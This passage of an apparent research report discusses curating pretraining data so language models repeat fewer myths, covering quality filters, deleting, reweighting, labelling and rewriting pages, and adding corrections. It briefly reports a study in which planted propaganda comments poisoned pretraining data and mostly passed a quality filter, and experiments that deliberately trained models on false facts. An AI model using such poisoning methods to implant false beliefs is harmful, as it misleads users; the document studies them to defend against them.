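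The classifier in *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind DCLM, learned from chatbot and Reddit text, much like Olmo 3's. Newer classifiers look for similar qualities:

- *CuraWeb* (2026) scores pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety.
- *MiniCPM4* (2025) uses examples of good text that include teaching materials and textbook-style passages written by language models.
- *TBDFiltering* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu instructions.

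Curators also change the weight of each source during training. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, an open Swiss model trained in five stages. Later stages used more mathematics and code, along with text that had higher educational scores, and the last stage added Wikipedia.

*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks facts. A misinformation classifier screens a pool of high-quality Chinese and English websites, and a strong language model corrects the errors it can. The account of the training data doesn't give the classifier's error rate or its effect on the model's answers. The check covers only sites the developers already consider good, so it would miss most shops that sell magnetic bracelets.

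### Do quality classifiers favour accurate pages?

FineWeb-Edu's classifier reached an F1 score of 82% when tested against Llama's ratings. In a comparison of small models, filtering the training text raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Educational text helps a model pass exams. But few exam questions concern popular errors, and the gain could come from covering more science rather than covering it more accurately. Filtering for educational text also reduced the share of pages about business, finance and law, which may include many of the pages that explain dismissal or copyright correctly.

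There is some evidence that quality filters let manipulated pages through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), 47% of the pages with planted comments passed Dolma 3's quality filter.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give a formula for when a filter makes a model more accurate. They assume that a large, well-trained model gives each answer as often as it appears in similar training examples. Let p be the share of relevant text with the correct answer, t the share of that correct text the filter keeps, and f the share of incorrect text it keeps. After filtering, the correct share is:

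new p = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f ÷ t)

A filter helps only if it keeps a larger share of the correct text than of the incorrect text. The table applies this test to hypothetical filters, using the claim about magnets and arthritis. In Dolma, 34% of the documents that take a side on that claim reject it.

| Accurate pages kept | False pages kept | Accurate share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 34% |
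| 20% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |

The first filter discards nine-tenths of the text without changing the balance. The third filter makes the balance worse, which could happen if sellers write clearer pages than doctors do.

Researchers could test which row describes a real classifier by running the classifier on pages that Jia and colleagues' method has already labelled. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of its source text, so its classifier might keep only nine of 100 labelled pages. Comparing the average scores of supporting and opposing pages would therefore require fewer labels than comparing how many of each it keeps.

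Mohri and colleagues also counted how often web text supports true statements, which few studies have done. They searched Common Crawl for text related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. The averages imply support ratios of about 92% for medical genetics, 94% for both astronomy and college biology, and 100% for world religions. These figures provide little evidence about popular myths, because the subjects were chosen for their rare, easily searched keywords. But they suggest that web text usually agrees with textbooks on questions that few people argue about.

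### Removing documents

Suppose a curator's classifier correctly labels 90% of supporting documents and 90% of opposing documents, and the curator deletes everything it labels as supporting. The table shows how this would change the estimated counts for Dolma.

| Claim | False pages deleted | Rebuttals deleted by mistake | Support ratio before | Support ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 41,400 of 46,000 | 10,200 of 102,000 | 31% | 5% |
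| Magnets help arthritis | 297 of 330 | 17 of 170 | 66% | 18% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 297 of 330 | 800 of 8,000 | 4% | 0.5% |

Even an imperfect classifier would greatly reduce all three ratios. For microchips, however, it would delete more than two rebuttals for every false page, even though the ratio was already low. The estimated counts have wide margins of error, so the curator should check a sample by hand before deleting anything.

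The computing cost would be modest because a keyword search narrows the corpus first. At 1,000 tokens a page, the 148,000 documents that take a side on vaccines and autism contain about 150 million tokens, out of 2.3 trillion in Dolma. Most of the money would go to paying specialists to define each claim and check the labels.

A model that never encounters a myth in training may fail to recognise it later. If a curator removed every page about microchips in vaccines, the model would have no rebuttal to use when a user asked how the chips work. Deleting only the pages that support the myth largely avoids this, because the remaining rebuttals normally state the myth before rejecting it. That wouldn't help with the invented moss tea for migraine, which no specialist has rebutted, so a curator would have to add a correction.

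Some false text may also be useful. Mohri and colleagues cite research suggesting that toxic text in pretraining makes toxic behaviour easier to remove afterwards, though this may not be true of factual errors.

Their own experiments raise a broader objection to filtering. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but with enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more did best on the whole sample. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. They estimate that for all of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would start to give better results at around 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

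These experiments mainly measured how well models predict other text, not whether their answers are true. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough documents naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach a model the wrong capital. Their results therefore support loosening broad quality filters, but not keeping pages that assert a known falsehood.

Researchers could test the effect of removing pages directly by pretraining two small models on copies of the same corpus, one of which lacks the pages supporting a dozen claims. They would need to question several saved versions of each model, because Olmo 3's answers sometimes changed sharply from one saved version to the next.

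### Removing whole sites

Removing a whole site takes less work than judging its pages one by one, because it requires only a list of addresses. State media supply so few of FineWeb's English pages that removing the government-controlled outlets would barely shrink the English corpus. But it would also remove their accurate reporting, and it would remove a much larger share of the text in a language such as Uyghur.

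To respect site owners' wishes, Apertus's developers checked which sites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted those sites' pages from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens. Reliable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to block crawlers, so the deletion may have made the remaining news text less accurate. Measuring the support ratio for a few claims before and after the deletion would show whether it did.

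Removing sources can also suppress a minority view that later proves right. If curators in the early 1980s had deleted text that contradicted the consensus on stomach ulcers, they would have lost the first reports that bacteria cause ulcers. One safeguard is to delete only claims that good studies have tested directly and found false, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, and to leave research papers in the corpus. This protects a new hypothesis supported by data, but not a correct idea that so far appears only on a patient forum.

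Someone also has to decide what the consensus is. A company or government with that power could misuse it, particularly in history, where governments promote some of the falsehoods. Curators could reduce the risk by publishing each claim they act on, with the evidence, the date and, for law, the jurisdiction, so that others can challenge it. They should not act where specialists disagree.

Ordinary quality filters aren't neutral either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. A published list of claims would be easier to dispute than a bias hidden in a classifier.

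### More weight for expert text

A curator can repeat accurate pages instead of deleting false ones. Olmo 3's mix allows a document to appear at most seven times. If the 170 or so documents that reject magnets for arthritis each appeared seven times and the 330 supporting ones appeared once, the support ratio would fall from 66% to 22%. Varied documents may work better than copies, since Slocum and colleagues found that variety helped an implanted fact carry over to related questions.

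Tests of giving more weight to reputable sources in general have had mixed results. The *DataComp-LM* experiments scored models on a core set of benchmark tasks, where higher is better:

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fifth of pages with the strongest links from other pages | 27.5 | 26.1 |
| Use Wikipedia instead of chatbot instructions and Reddit answers as the examples of good text | 41.0 | 35.7 |
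| Mix Wikipedia, books, research papers and similar sources into C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Mix the same sources into the filtered DCLM corpus | 31.1 | 29.9 |

Model size differs between rows, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. Expert sources raised the score for the weaker corpus and slightly lowered it for the stronger one. The benchmarks measure general knowledge and language skills, so a model could lose a point on them and still repeat fewer myths.

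Curators also have to choose trusted sources according to the claim. For learning styles, they would need to favour reviews of experiments over professional teaching sites.

### Source and date labels

A developer could begin each document with a short label giving its source, date and, for legal text, jurisdiction. A 20-token label adds 2% to the length of a 1,000-token page. Labeling suits repealed statutes and former medical guidelines better than deletion, because it keeps the pages available while marking them as old.

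The evidence that labels help comes from small or artificial experiments. Models learned which named sources to trust in the experiments with invented arithmetic and with two news outlets, but neither experiment involved ordinary web pages.

Dates are also hard to obtain. A crawl records when it collected a page, which may be years after someone wrote it, and the Internet Archive's records are incomplete.

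Labels in the corpus wouldn't be enough on their own, because users' questions don't include them. Someone who asks when to give a baby peanuts won't add "according to a current guideline". Developers would have to use post-training to teach the model to answer as a reliable, current source would.

### Rewriting false pages

Rewriting a page to reject a false claim changes the support ratio more than deleting it. If 330 pages support a false claim about magnets and 170 reject it, deleting 100 of the supporting pages would reduce the ratio from 66% to 58%, while rewriting them would reduce it to 46%.

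In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested corrected versions of real posts. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers further trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the false posts, corrected versions of them or unrelated background text. They did three training runs for each kind of text and asked each resulting model 12 questions about the fires. Models trained on the false posts asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had made arrests for arson, compared with three of 36 for the corrected posts and one of 36 for the background text. But half of the answers from models trained on corrected posts gave a wrong number of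 charges.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When the posts gave the correct number, 24, but called the cases "arrests for arson", the models asserted arson arrests in 58% of their answers. When the posts gave the inflated number, 183, but described the cases as charges, none of the answers did. A curator who corrected only the number would have left the false claim about arrests in place. A search for "183" would also have missed more than half of the 15 false answers in the first experiment.

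Rewriting requires a model that doesn't share the error. In Richter and colleagues' test, chatbots often failed to challenge neuromyths in requests for teaching ideas, so similar models might polish a lesson on learning styles without correcting it. Some documents shouldn't be rewritten. A Soviet newspaper's account of the Kyshtym disaster is evidence of what officials told the public, and a rewritten version would falsify the record.

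### Adding correct statements

If nobody has rebutted a false claim, someone has to write the correction. Morgan Wack's research suggests that adding such corrections can help. The Tian and Rizoiu study shows what can happen when a model is trained on correct statements only after it has learned the false ones.

They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In a direct test, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the true and false capitals. They also tested the models with a game that used eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed program chose the card that best matched its answers. The program could tolerate one wrong answer.

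After training on 1,000 false statements about each target country, eight models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 3% to 21% of the time. These rates were 2 to 14 percentage points higher than for models trained on true statements.

The researchers then tried to repair some of these models by training them further on text that left out the target countries, but the error remained. In one study, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Removing the source of a false statement from later training may therefore not correct a model that has already learned it.

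In the main repair experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B first trained on text in which false capitals replaced all the true ones, then on matching true statements. After this correction, it preferred the true capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests, but its answers led to the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction.

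Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions that depend on it. However, the models trained on false information had chosen the right card in 81% to 94% of games before correction, so most of the damage appeared during correction. Afterward, they chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, and their yes-or-no answers were almost random, which looks more like a lost ability than a lingering false belief.

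In a second repair experiment, the false statements appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them, which is closer to a real corpus. Correction raised the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, while the share of games won fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The corrected models did worse than models never trained on the false statements in some runs and better in others.

The severe loss therefore comes from three runs of one small model in an extreme setting. In repeat runs with Llama and Gemma, even models that had not been trained on false statements lost the ability to play after the correction, so those runs can't isolate the effect of the false statements. All the experiments also used further training with heavy exposure to false statements, which made up about 35% of the training text in the main game runs with the smaller Qwen models.

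The results still support including corrections during pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. They also show that a direct question is a poor test of whether a correction worked. After correcting a claim about chelation, for example, researchers should ask the model to draft a treatment plan as well as whether chelation works.

### Can a model judge its own training text?

Checking every statement in a corpus against an expert source would be very expensive. A possible alternative is to use the model's own estimates of which statements are true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with three models of about seven billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning, a short later stage of training.

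The researchers had each model write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. They split the text into individual claims and trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity which were correct. They then trained the model on the claims the classifier predicted were correct, and compared the result with that of training on Wikipedia text about the same subjects.

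| Training text for Mistral 7B | Correct claims in biographies | Correct claims in medical definitions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30% | 35% |
| Wikipedia text | 55% | 57% |
| Wikipedia text, keeping only claims the model seemed to believe | 67% | 64% |
| The model's own text, keeping only claims it seemed to believe | 77% | 69% |

Training on the model's own text produced more accurate answers than training on Wikipedia, even though the model's text contained more errors. A likely reason is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it doesn't know. The trained models also became more cautious. The best version of Mistral declined to answer 29% of the biography questions, and its biographies contained about ten claims instead of 63.

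This method suits errors that come from guessing. It would do little about popular errors, because the claim that red enrages bulls would pass the test if the model had learned it. Using the same test to filter a pretraining corpus could even remove the correction, if the correct account were less familiar to the model. Claims on which web text and experts disagree still require an outside source.

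### When post-training would be cheaper

Changing a pretraining corpus has no effect until someone trains a new model on it, whereas developers can repeat post-training on an existing model. Further training made Alpaca more truthful on TruthfulQA, and a simple instruction made chatbots challenge more neuromyths. Even the models trained on the false bushfire posts did not claim arson arrests in any of 12 answers when the question supplied the correct legal categories.

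Correcting the corpus has advantages over these methods. Developers reuse filtered corpora, so one correction can benefit many models, including base models that others will adapt. Post-training may also teach a model to reject claims in general, including true ones as well as myths.

A model's answers can help developers choose between changing the training text and changing post-training. If both the base model and the assistant get a claim wrong when asked about it directly, the training text is worth checking. If the assistant answers the direct question correctly but accepts the same false claim when a question presupposes it, the model has probably learned the right answer, and post-training is likely to be the cheaper fix.

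### Which claims to correct first

A curator with a limited budget might start with the false claims that appear in the most documents. The table compares ranking by document count with a ranking that also depends on how often a model repeats the claim, how much harm a false answer does and how easy the error is to correct. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Supporting documents | Answers that repeat it | Harm of a false answer | Errors that better text would prevent | Priority |
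|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 50,000 | 2% | 100 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Gauss invented Gaussian elimination | 20,000 | 60% | 1 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Pupils learn more when lessons match their learning style | 15,000 | 50% | 10 | 30% | 1.5 |
| A Missouri employer needs a good reason to fire someone | 3,000 | 40% | 30 | 70% | 8.4 |

The priority is the product of the three columns before it, so for the Missouri claim it is 0.40 × 30 × 0.70 = 8.4. That claim ranks first even though it has the fewest supporting documents, followed by learning styles, vaccines and Gauss. A curator who went by document counts alone would start with vaccines, which the model already handles well, and then spend time on a harmless mistake about Gauss.

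The formula leaves out the number of documents because the share of false answers already reflects their influence. The number still affects the workload, since 3,000 pages take less time to check than 50,000.

The order depends heavily on the harm scores, which are matters of judgement. If a false answer about vaccines scored 1,000 instead of 100, the priority of vaccines would rise to 10 and they would rank first. They would also rank first if users asked about them ten times as often as about the other subjects and the curator multiplied each priority by the number of questions. Curators should therefore publish the scores with the ranking and check whether reasonable changes to the scores would reorder it.

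The share of answers that repeat a claim is the easiest column to measure, because curators only need to question an existing model. They could measure it first and skip the document count for any claim that models rarely repeat even when asked questions worded as if it were true.
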